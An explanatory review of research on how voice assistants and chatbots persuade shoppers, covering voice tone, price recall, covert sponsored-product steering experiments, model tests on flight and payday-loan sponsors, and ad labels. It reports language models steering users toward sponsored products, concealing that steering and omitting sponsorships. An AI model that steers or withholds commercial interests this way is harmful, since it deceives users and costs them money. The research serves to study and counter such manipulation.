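Some people spotted the tactic and considered it normal. One participant said the assistant that resisted cancellation was "basically like you have an employee of the company in your house", but saw little wrong with that because companies do the same online. Others found the assistant helpful, and some didn't seem to realise that it could have worked differently. People who thought a scenario was realistic were less likely to call it problematic, possibly because they were used to such things.

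The survey measured whether people objected to a trick more than whether they noticed it. Owens and colleagues chose the word "problematic" because it was broader than "deceptive", so a person could recognise a trick and not object to it. None of the scenarios included a paid product. The closest was the weather app scenario, where the assistant promoted its own service over another company's, and about half of respondents objected.

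The participants' own experiences came closer to a hidden commercial agenda. When asked whether a voice assistant had ever tried to trick, manipulate or deceive them, 22 of the 93 said yes. One had asked Alexa about the best grill cleaner, and Alexa replied that Amazon had a certain brand in stock and offered to order it.

### Do people follow advice more when they hear it?

The strongest evidence that speech affects how people judge a recommendation comes from *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav. In five online experiments with 6,103 adults, people were more likely to follow a recommendation they heard than one they read. It made no difference whether the voice was human or automated, or whether the choice was real or hypothetical.

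*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an earlier poster by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), describes two experiments in which people followed spoken recommendations more than written ones. In one, 396 people chose among three products in each of several categories after hearing or reading a recommendation for one of them. In the other, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to complete the one they picked.

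In a further experiment with 724 people, participants followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though the spoken recommender seemed less human to them. This counts against the obvious explanation that a voice is persuasive because it feels like a person. The 2023 paper proposes that at least part of the effect arises because spoken words vanish, which gives people a sense of urgency and makes them want to settle the matter.

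Two Dutch-led experiments suggest the opposite. In *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo (2020) asked 180 people to imagine having eight friends over for dinner and asking an assistant which chocolate to buy for the dessert. The assistant recommended a made-up brand. Participants heard the recommendation from a smart speaker, heard it from a phone or read it on a phone's screen. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to follow it and how worried they would be about using the assistant at home.

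| | Likelihood of following the advice | Worry about security | Recognition of a persuasion attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a phone | 4.63 | 4.66 | 5.57 |
| Voice on a phone | 4.47 | 4.37 | 5.08 |
| Voice on a smart speaker | 3.97 | 5.14 | 5.35 |

Text on a phone screen was the most persuasive, but it was clearly more persuasive only than the smart speaker. The phone's voice was nearly as persuasive as the text. The smart speaker also caused the most worry about security, though the difference was reliable only when compared with the phone's voice.

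Those who read the recommendation were the most aware that it was a persuasion attempt and also the most willing to follow it, which makes the last column odd if one expects people to resist what they recognise as advertising. Across the whole sample, people who recognised the attempt were slightly less willing to follow the advice, but this didn't explain the differences between the devices.

In the second experiment, reported in *Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022), 450 people in the Netherlands asked a working assistant for a pasta recipe. It listed eleven ingredients, five of them with brand names. One group talked with the assistant, another talked with it and saw the conversation in writing, and a third typed and read its replies.

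The researchers proposed two ways a voice might weaken people's persuasion knowledge. It might seem human, so that users would think of the conversation as social, or it might take more mental effort to follow, leaving less attention for spotting a sales pitch. The results supported neither explanation. People rated the text assistant as more human-like than the voice-only one, with averages of 4.20 and 3.59 on a seven-point scale. The synthetic voice may have reminded them that they were dealing with a machine, whereas readers could imagine a voice for themselves. Text also had an indirect commercial advantage, since people who found the assistant more human-like thought better of the brands and were more willing to buy them.

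Voice seemed to take slightly more effort. But people who reported more effort were a little more likely to recognise the selling, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Concentrating on the conversation may have made them more alert to its content. The experiment didn't control how much effort people made, so it could also be that those who suspected a sales pitch listened harder.

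The researchers excluded 398 people who had barely interacted with the assistant or couldn't recall its recommendation. These exclusions matter because people who half-listen to a recipe while doing something else are the most likely to miss a brand name slipped into it, and they are also fairly typical users of a kitchen speaker. The final groups were also uneven, with 113 people in the voice group and 203 in the text group, and the text group was more familiar with virtual assistants. The researchers adjusted for that familiarity, but those left in the voice group may still have been unusually attentive.

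One of the study's minor results is perhaps more worrying than the main ones. Most participants couldn't recall any of the brands when asked to write a shopping list from memory, but when shown a list of items, they ticked a little over two of the five on average. People can therefore buy a brand that they couldn't have named from memory.

### Why the experiments disagree

Mariadassou and colleagues observed what people chose. Voorveld and Araujo, like Ischen and colleagues, asked people how likely they were to buy something. A sense of urgency matters when people have to decide, but it has little effect when they are filling in a questionnaire about chocolate for an imaginary dinner.

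Whether participants can decline to choose may matter just as much. In *Not-so Easy Listening*, Munz and Morwitz reported fifteen experiments on voice shopping. Listeners had more trouble than readers telling options apart, and they more often took the recommended item or put off choosing. If an experiment requires everyone to pick something, people who would have put it off must pick too, and the recommended item is the easiest choice. If participants can answer that they probably wouldn't buy, the same difficulty may lead to reluctance to buy instead.

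Voorveld and Araujo's result may also have more to do with smart speakers than with speech. If voices were unpersuasive in general, the voice on the phone should have done badly too. People who worry that a speaker is listening to them may be less likely to take its advice, although the researchers found no evidence that worry about security explained the result. Because the experiment divided 180 people among three devices, it could easily miss or exaggerate a modest difference.

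Alternatively, people may defer to a voice only while they have no reason to doubt it. Voorveld and Araujo's participants recognised a recommendation for an unfamiliar chocolate brand as advertising almost at once. Their average agreement with statements such as "The recommendation feels like an ad" was 5.3 out of 7. The experiments on the 2019 poster don't mention any sponsor. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to vary both the voice and the sponsorship, and let participants choose to buy nothing.

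The experiments with real choices are much larger than the ones with stated intentions, and are better evidence of what people will do in a shop. But they don't show that people like or trust a brand more after hearing about it, and the Dutch results give some reason to think that people don't.

### Listeners lose track of prices

A provider can benefit from speech without recommending anything. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) reports eleven studies of whether people who shop by voice are more likely to pay for an upgrade. In one, 218 students ordered an imaginary iPad and chose between delivery in 14 days for $2.75 and in two days for $11.75. Among those who used a voice assistant, 51.9% chose the faster delivery, compared with 23.8% of those who typed to a chatbot with the same script and 23.2% of those who used an ordinary web page. The effect therefore appeared only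 when people talked and listened, not when they typed the conversation.

The gap was smaller when students spent real money that the researchers had given them. When offered a coffee, or a coffee with a snack for about a dollar more, 74.1% of students chose the snack by voice and 60.0% chose it on a web page. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but a similar test with a real choice of delivery speed did find a significant difference.

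To find out why, Park and colleagues had people buy an imaginary box of chocolates through Alexa or on a web page, then tested their memory. Alexa users gave an average of 1.35 correct answers about prices, against 2.47 for web users. Both groups averaged 1.51 on flavours. It seems people can take in "crunchy hazelnut with gold flakes" as they hear it, but have to do arithmetic to judge whether $34.99 is a lot more than $20.99. In a similar study with headphones, the price difference between two delivery speeds also seemed smaller to listeners than to readers.

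Another experiment tested listening and speaking separately. People who heard the offer and answered with a keyboard or mouse still upgraded more, but people who read it and answered aloud did not.

Some shoppers treat a high price as a sign that Amazon is putting its profits first. They take in prices less well by voice than on a screen, so they are more likely to miss that sign. The provider can therefore state the prices of both options correctly and still sell more of the expensive one than it would on a screen.

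Park and colleagues also studied real customers in 15,585 households that could rent films with a remote control and later began using a voice assistant as well. The average rental price was 21.8% higher in the six months after the change than in the six months before, although households rented slightly fewer films. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the households chose when to start using the voice assistant, and something else may have changed at the same time.

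An experiment in Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* seems to contradict these findings. People who wanted to reorder some snack bars learned that the bars were unavailable, and the assistant offered a better substitute, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to. In Park and colleagues' studies, listeners had accepted an upgrade more often than readers.

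Both results make sense if listeners lose track of numbers. In Park and colleagues' studies, the cost was a number and the benefit was easy to grasp, such as a seat with a better view. In Munz's, listeners had to compare the product with the old one to see its advantages. A provider that knows this can choose which facts to put into words. It might tell a customer that battery B "lasts longer" and leave the customer to work out the extra cost.

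The same knowledge can help the customer. Munz found that listeners did better when the assistant made the comparison for them, for example by saying how many more grams of protein the new bar had than the old one. An assistant could just as easily compare prices this way, by saying "this one costs nine dollars more".

All of these results come from fairly rigid assistants, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that smoother conversation may make listening less tiring. Alexa+ can answer a follow-up question about a price, which helps users who think to ask. Experience alone may not help much, since in a study that Park and colleagues mention only briefly, people who had used voice assistants more showed a stronger tendency to upgrade.

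### The sound of the voice

The comparison so far has been between speech and text, but a provider also chooses what kind of voice to use and can change it without changing the answer's wording.

*Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) compared three synthetic male voices. One was Joey, an older Amazon voice made by joining pieces of recorded speech. The other two came from neural networks and sounded more natural. Fifty listeners found the neural voices easier to understand, more pleasant and better suited to suggesting meals.

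The researchers then had 101 other people choose between two meals four times. Some heard both meals described in Joey's voice. The rest heard one meal described by Joey and the other by a neural voice. The researchers swapped the voices for some participants so that a tastier meal couldn't explain the result. People tended to choose the meal the neural voice described, and the effect was small to medium.

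Afterwards, participants rated seven things that might have influenced them, including the ingredients, their health and how the assistant presented the meal. Presentation got the lowest average rank, although only three of the other six were clearly above it. People who said the voice mattered to them weren't reliably the ones who had followed the neural voice. This is fairly good evidence that people underestimate the effect.

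Naturalness may not have been the cause, however. Joey spoke at 100 words a minute, while the neural voices spoke at 150 and 180, and Joey's pitch varied less, so people may have found the voice boring. Most assistants also don't use different voices for different products. But if each company's agent had its own voice, the company with the better voice would have an advantage unrelated to its products. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use a less appealing voice for options it doesn't want users to choose, such as cancelling a subscription.

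*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects in this field. The study tested five tones of synthetic female speech in Mandarin Chinese (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain), each in a normal and an exaggerated version. In the main study, 36 people heard recommendations and claims on a website and clicked on their choices. When participants had to pick one option over others, the researchers measured how often they chose the promoted option.

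| Share choosing the promoted option | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Exaggerated authoritative voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Question answering | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

In the question-answering task, the promoted option was false. The authoritative voice was slower and lower than an ordinary assistant's, and it apparently made false information much more convincing.

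Zhang and colleagues also express the rise in shopping as an increase of 2,027.6%. That figure is so high almost entirely because so few people chose the product with the neutral voice. The shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 950%. The change from 2.9% to 61.7% is still large, but there are several reasons not to expect it when people use voice assistants at home.

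The participants were young, with an average age of 22.6, and the researchers found them through personal contacts. Nobody spent their own money or had to live with a bad product. Each person heard many voices in quick succession, so an authoritative one would have stood out more than the voice of an assistant they hear every day. Results for the neutral voice, which served as the baseline, also varied between comparisons. In the question-answering task, people chose the promoted option in that voice 22.7% of the time in the comparison with the authoritative tone and 34.8% in the comparison with the friendly one. The neutral voice was the same in both, so the difference must come from the material or the people in each comparison.

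The study is better evidence of whether a tone of voice helps or hurts than of how much, and the effect varied with the tone, its strength and the task. When the aim was to get people to buy, an emotional tone raised their intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but exaggerating it removed most of the gain. An urgent tone helped a little at normal strength but backfired when exaggerated. One participant said it had motivated them at first and then made them resist. In question answering, friendly and urgent voices made people trust the information less, and one participant thought the friendly voice sounded too casual for the subject.

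A provider therefore can't rely on a warmer voice alone to increase sales. It could, however, test different tones on its customers, collect far more data than 36 people can supply, and keep whichever tone led to the most purchases.

When the researchers asked at the end, participants identified the tone with 76.1% accuracy overall. In interviews, many said that the voice had mattered, unlike the people in Dubiel and colleagues' study. But they had just spent half an hour with contrasting voices and were answering questions about them. A person can also recognise that a voice sounds authoritative without realising that somebody chose it to sell a product.

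### A human name

Voorveld and Araujo tested a simpler way to make an assistant seem human. Half of the participants got a chocolate recommendation from an assistant called Charlie, and the other half from an assistant with no human name. Charlie's group was more likely to follow the advice (4.56 against 4.15 out of 7), thought better of the brand and worried less about the assistant influencing their freedom of choice (3.48 against 4.02).

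Charlie's group was slightly more aware of the persuasion attempt, although that difference may be due to chance, so the name didn't make people less alert to it. They seem to have recognised the advertisement and minded it less, which suggests that awareness may not be enough for people to protect themselves. The effect was about the same in speech and in text, so a human name could also have this effect in a typed chatbot.

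Human-likeness doesn't always help the seller. Park and colleagues also had people order earphones over an audio call from a real person who followed the voicebot's script. In this group, 39.5% paid for faster delivery, compared with 62.9% of those who talked to the bot. People probably find another person easier to follow, so they keep better track of the price. If so, a more human-sounding assistant might reduce accidental overspending while making people more comfortable with its advice.

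In a survey of 679 smart-speaker users in the United States, those who humanised the device more tended to object less to covert data collection. Thinking of a speaker as a companion may make people less likely to see it as a device a company uses to record them. It is also possible that people who don't much mind being recorded find it easier to treat the speaker as a companion.

Voorveld and Araujo's experiment doesn't settle this. Giving the assistant a human name had no clear effect on worries about privacy or security, only on worries about autonomy. However, a name humanises an assistant only very slightly, and participants spent about a minute with an imaginary assistant, while owners may use a real one for years.

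## Whether people notice when an assistant steers them to sponsored products

The advertisement in Voorveld and Araujo's study was easy to spot because the assistant recommended a single chocolate brand that nobody had heard of. A shopper who asks for something to read and gets five plausible books has far fewer clues about whether any of them are sponsored.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often people chose sponsored books and how often they noticed the selling. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly marked one title in five as sponsored, at random. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had already found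 that conversational AI can shift what consumers prefer, but the 2026 study was larger and used a realistic shop.

### Five ways to sell the same books

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in January and February 2026, and registered their predictions beforehand. They divided people into five groups of about 400:

- *Search placement*: an ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top.
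- *Chat placement*: a chatbot offered five books in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored one came first, but the chatbot described all five neutrally.
- *Open steering*: the display was the same, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.
- *Labelled steering*: the chatbot had the same instruction, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
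- *Concealed steering*: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

"Open" means only that the chatbot had no orders to hide its aim. Nobody told the shoppers in that group about it.

Each chatbot ran on one of five language models, chosen at random. Two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three were American (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2). The researchers found no reliable differences between the models.

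| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Open steering | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled steering | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed steering | 40.7% | 9.5% |

One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The search page's rate of 22.4% is therefore not clear evidence that its placement had any effect. People using the chat picked sponsored books more often than chance, but not reliably more often than people using the search page.

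The chat-placement and open-steering groups saw the same display with the sponsored book in the same position, so the 34.4-percentage-point gap between them shows the effect of the chatbot's words. About one shopper in three chose a sponsored book because of what the chatbot wrote. At least in text, an advertiser gets far less from buying only the first position than from also having the assistant promote the product.

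The label and warning together made less difference than the researchers had predicted. The share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way, so the label and warning may also have had a modest benefit. Even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

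### What the chatbot wrote

Salvi and colleagues compared how the steering chatbots described sponsored and other books. With open steering, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. The chatbot also tied those books to the reader's tastes more often (by 65 points). It was more likely to add claims about their acclaim that nobody could check against the catalogue (by 43 points), but it rarely made outright false claims.

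The chatbot also presented unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for them than for sponsored books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. It wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book.

Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the chatbot cast more doubt on the alternatives. Extra praise for the sponsored book had no such link, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained plenty of it. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbot used, so these patterns can't prove which ones worked. But they suggest that people's persuasion knowledge may lead them to watch for the wrong tactics. A shopper on guard against gushing about a sponsored battery could miss that the assistant had called its rival "fine for basic use".

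Adding the label hardly changed what the chatbot wrote, except that it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### How much people wanted what they chose

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead (when the researchers tried two dollars, almost everyone took the money). Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, those it steered should have been more likely to take the dollar.

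Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, which seems a little strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to the book they chose, so most can't have cared much about it. It is probably easier to change someone's mind about a book they would swap for a dollar than about a laptop. The test does show that people didn't value their choice noticeably less after steering.

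The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three steering groups. About 35% had kept their book the first time, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

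The fall was just as large in the labelled group, whose members already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books. They may have read the labels without realising how strongly it was promoting those books. Or they may have disliked learning that they had been in a study of AI manipulation, whatever they thought of the book.

Because of practical problems, nobody got an e-book, and the researchers paid people the price of the book instead. This came up only after everyone had chosen, so it can't have affected the results.

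### How many people noticed

The detection score combines two answers people gave after shopping. They first said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

With open steering, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they identified were the right ones. Multiplying these rates (0.223 × 0.801) gives about 17.9%, the score in the table. The score is low mainly because more than three-quarters of people noticed nothing.

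Suspicion alone is a poor sign of detection. In the search group, people who reported bias were right only 24.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. The published scores imply that about 12% of that group and 10% of the chat-placement group reported bias. Compared with chat placement, open steering led about 34 more people per hundred to choose a sponsored book, but only about 13 more to report bias.

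The score doesn't penalise people for missing books, so someone who named one sponsored book and overlooked three others got full marks. It also probably understates what the labelled group noticed. Their 35.1% looks surprisingly low for people with the word "Sponsored" on the screen, but someone who had read the warning may not have considered an announced promotion "bias", and would then have scored zero.

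Concealment lowered both detection and persuasion. The share of people reporting bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, not far above the level in the placement groups, and the chatbot's advantage over chat placement shrank from 34.4 points to 13.8. The chatbot was harder to notice largely because it promoted the sponsored books less, writing shorter pitches, appealing less to the reader's tastes and describing the other books more fairly. A provider that told its assistant to be discreet would therefore lose more than half of the gain from steering. It would still sell to about 14 more people in every hundred than it would with chat placement, with hardly any customers noticing the steering.

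### When the promoted product is worse

Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average, and readers who followed the chatbot may have lost nothing.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people set up an imaginary savings plan and choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund charged a higher fee on each payment, and the other took a larger percentage at the end. If someone pays in *x* each period, a fund with a purchase fee *b* and a final fee *a* pays out in proportion to (*x* − *b*) × (1 − *a*). Market returns multiply both payouts by the same amount, so one fund is better however the market does, and choosing the other is a mistake.

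Suppose fund A charges 1 per payment and 5% at the end, while fund B charges 3 per payment and 1% at the end. Someone who makes a single payment of 100 would get 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 from A and 97 × 0.99 = 96.03 from B. Someone who pays in 20 would do better with A, getting 18.05 rather than 16.83. Few people will work this out in their heads, which is why they might want advice.

Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. The effects were about the same when the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. Human advisers who had no financial training and worked for a commission also influenced people's choices, but less.

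The same skill can help or harm the customer, depending on the instruction. The participants couldn't easily see which fund was better, just as a shopper can't easily tell which battery will last longer.

### Whether models go along with a sponsor

In the experiments above, the researchers ordered the chatbots to sell. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined what models do when the company's request leaves them some choice. They had 23 language models help customers book flights on a travel site. The instructions said that the site earned commission from certain airlines and suggested favouring them. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at roughly half the price.

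Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Customers whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poorer. A customer's apparent wealth therefore affects how far the assistant serves their interests, even if the difference looks like consideration for people who can't spare the money. In a further test, when the customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time.

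Next, Wu and colleagues had customers ask to book a particular unsponsored airline. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. When a model did so, it left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, though the researchers found no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left out the sponsorship, although it was among the models least inclined to recommend the sponsored flight in the first test.

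The View from the Wing travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that this only shows models following instructions, not that ChatGPT or any other assistant is steering its users. That is right about today's products, but a provider writes its own assistant's instructions, so it matters whether a mild hint is enough to make the assistant favor sponsors. The models also differed too much for instruction-following to be the whole explanation. When a customer in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at most 1% of the time, while every other model in that test did so at least 60% of the time.

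The blog also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller may choose to pay more to fly Emirates instead of British Airways. People do choose airlines this way, but Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so the expensive flight wasn't on a better airline on average.

Telling a model to put the customer first may not stop it from promoting sponsored products. Many models did shift towards the customer when instructed to act only in the customer's interest, though often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite and recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Nobody has explained why. A provider that adds such an instruction without testing it could therefore make its assistant promote sponsored products more.

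### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI pair did so 53.0% of the time. The main finding holds up, but the exact percentages are less certain. Another language model read each reply to decide which flight it recommended, and the average for the ten was 47%, 65% or 71% for the same replies, depending on which model did this.

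They then tested what a customer could do about it, by adding one short request to the customer's message.

| What the customer adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
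| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the table may have contributed little, despite the paper's title. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without the rule.

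The rule is useful for flights because most people know they want a cheap one at a decent hour. Someone looking for the best lamp for a child's room has no equally simple rule to give. A request can also affect only what the model does with the options it receives. In the experiment, the model had both flights, but a provider could remove the cheap one before the model receives the list, and then even a neutral table would leave it out.

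Customers also have to know to ask for a comparison table. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching this in schools, and a one-sentence request is easier to teach than how advertising auctions work. They accept that it won't help everyone. Someone who urgently needs money for rent is unlikely to ask for a comparison table first. In their version of the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models brought up payday lending in all 200 replies, and the ten open models in 958 of 1,000.

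### What people do after a recommendation

These experiments all used invented shops. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no sign of interest in it during the previous week, they compared that person's behaviour over the following seven days with their behaviour two, three and four weeks earlier.

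| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a shop's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

When the assistant mentioned a brand only in passing, the increases were less than half as large. The order in which the assistant named brands made little difference to later searches.

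Few people clicked a link in the answer. They mostly searched for the suggested brand themselves, which may well have felt like independent research. A user who is wary of the assistant and checks its suggestion may still look up only that brand.

The study can't prove that the recommendations caused the searches, because the recommendations weren't randomly assigned. Someone might hear a friend praise Garmin watches, ask ChatGPT about running watches in a way that leads it to suggest Garmin, and then search for Garmin. The friend's praise would have caused both the recommendation and the search.

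When Iannelli and Ai counted every mention of a brand, they found that people's visits to its site were already rising in the three days before the mention, since people often ask about things they already own. They therefore restricted the main analysis to people with no recent interest in the brand. Searches for competing brands that the same answers didn't name rose by only 0.6 points, which makes a general shopping mood an unlikely explanation. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a sudden interest in one particular brand.

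The two researchers didn't observe any purchases, and they left out voice assistants. Both work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement, and they withheld the number of participants as commercially sensitive. The study gives some idea of what advertisers might hope to gain from being the brand an assistant names, but it didn't cover paid recommendations, so it can't show whether users would react differently if they knew the brand had paid.

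### What should carry over to speech

All of these studies used text, and nobody seems to have published a spoken version of Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The closest evidence comes from voice-shopping studies such as one by Park and colleagues, who didn't test whether shoppers could detect a hidden sponsor.

The findings about models are probably the ones that apply best to voice assistants. Alexa's answers are generated as text, so an instruction to favour a sponsor affects them before they are converted to speech. A model that follows such an instruction in text will presumably also follow it on a speaker. Models that generate speech directly might behave differently, and they could also steer users through tone.

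Placement may matter more in speech than it did in the book experiment, where shoppers could swipe past the sponsored book and see four others. A smart speaker has to name one product first and may name only one. Munz and Morwitz found that listeners were more likely than readers to take the recommended item or to put off choosing. The 26.8% for chat placement is therefore a poor guide to the effect of being named first on a smart speaker.

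Steering as wordy as the chatbot's would be awkward to read aloud. At 150 words a minute, the 67 extra words for a sponsored book would take about 27 seconds, and most people would lose patience or realise that they were listening to a sales pitch. The concealed chatbot used only 29 extra words, which would take about 12 seconds. A voice assistant would probably have to be about that brief, so its effect might be closer to 40.7% than to 61.2%. But an assistant that names only one product doesn't need to criticise the alternatives, because the listener never hears about them.

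It is harder to guess whether listeners would notice steering more or less often than readers. A reader can look back and see that one book got a paragraph and the others a line each, while a listener has to remember. Bocconi University's *When Voice Guides Our Choice* describes an experiment in which readers quickly saw whether a vitamin was better or worse than a benchmark, but listeners had trouble keeping the details straight and gave ratings closer to the middle. People who can't tell that the sponsored product is worse lose one of the best clues that they are being steered. But the effort of listening may also make people more alert, and Ischen and colleagues found some hint of this.

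A spoken experiment would also need a different measure of whether people notice the steering. Most participants in Ischen and colleagues' study couldn't recall a single brand from the conversation, so asking listeners to name the favoured products would partly test their memory. It would be fairer to replay the options and ask which one the assistant had pushed.

A speaker without a screen can't show a comparison table, but its owner can still ask the assistant to compare batteries and find the cheapest ones that fit the torch. Asking for the cheapest suitable option worked well in typed requests about flights, and it would be easy to test in spoken ones.

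## Whether labels, explanations and user controls help

People only think to ask for the cheapest batteries that fit the torch if they already suspect that the assistant might favour something else. Disclosure requires the provider to reveal its commercial interest whether or not anyone asks. Providers can also explain how their assistants work or let people choose which ads they hear, and teachers can train people to recognise persuasion. Researchers have tested each of these measures, though often in text rather than speech.

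### A label in a spoken sentence

A spoken label helps only if the listener hears it, understands that someone paid, connects it to the right product and can do something about it. Suppose the maker of battery B has paid for a recommendation. The provider can put the label in three places:

| Position | What the listener hears | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "This is a paid ad. Battery B would suit your torch." | Someone with the tap running misses the first words |
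| Inside | "Battery B, a paid ad, would suit your torch." | The label passes quickly and sounds like part of the description |
| After | "Battery B would suit your torch. That was a paid ad." | The listener may already have said yes |

A spoken ad label lasts only about a second. The closest evidence on how people hear such labels comes from podcasts, where hosts often read out the ads. For *Ad Labelling in Podcasts* (2024), a study commissioned by Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, researchers played 24 clips to 47 people, most of them in discussion groups. Many participants usually listened to podcasts while cooking, cleaning or commuting, and their attention drifted in and out. In one clip, the hosts chatted for several minutes before mentioning a sponsor, and listeners thought the chat was part of the show.

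Even a written disclosure is easy to miss. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot, and some of them got answers containing personalised ads. About 49% of participants noticed no ads even with a disclosure. People generally noticed that the chatbot mentioned products, but they didn't necessarily think of this as advertising.

The wording of a label affects whether people understand it. Podcast listeners found "paid advertisement" the clearest term because it left little doubt that the advertiser controlled the message. "Sponsored by" also worked well and was more familiar. "Partnered with" and "brought to you by" suggested a relationship that might not involve money, and phrases like "our good friends" confused most people and irritated some. Google used similarly weak wording when it said its Assistant invites "partners" to share their tales.

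Listeners can easily connect a sponsorship label to the right product when the assistant names only one. If it names five and says that some are sponsored, they can't tell which. When a listener asks a follow-up question, such as whether battery B lasts longer than battery A, the answer may still be part of the promotion, even though the label came a sentence earlier. Podcast listeners wanted hosts to repeat the label in long ads, and an assistant could also repeat it whenever it answers a question about a sponsored product.

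Acting on the label takes more effort than ignoring it. Listeners can accept battery B in a word or two, but to find another, they have to make a new request without knowing what else is available. The assistant could make this easier by adding, "I can also name the best one that nobody paid to promote," which would take about four seconds to say.

### The answer first, then the ad

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer ads in written chatbot answers. They matched an ad to each of 258 conversations and placed it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two positions at a time, with both versions labelled "Sponsored" or both unlabelled. The researchers turned these choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so each position would score 0.25 if people had no preference.

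| Position of the ad | Overall preference without a label | Overall preference with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People liked an unlabelled ad most when it blended into the later part of the answer, and a labelled ad most when it came after the answer. They found ads at the front easiest to notice but liked them least. Both versions in each comparison had the same labelling, so the results don't show whether people prefer labelled ads to unlabelled ones.

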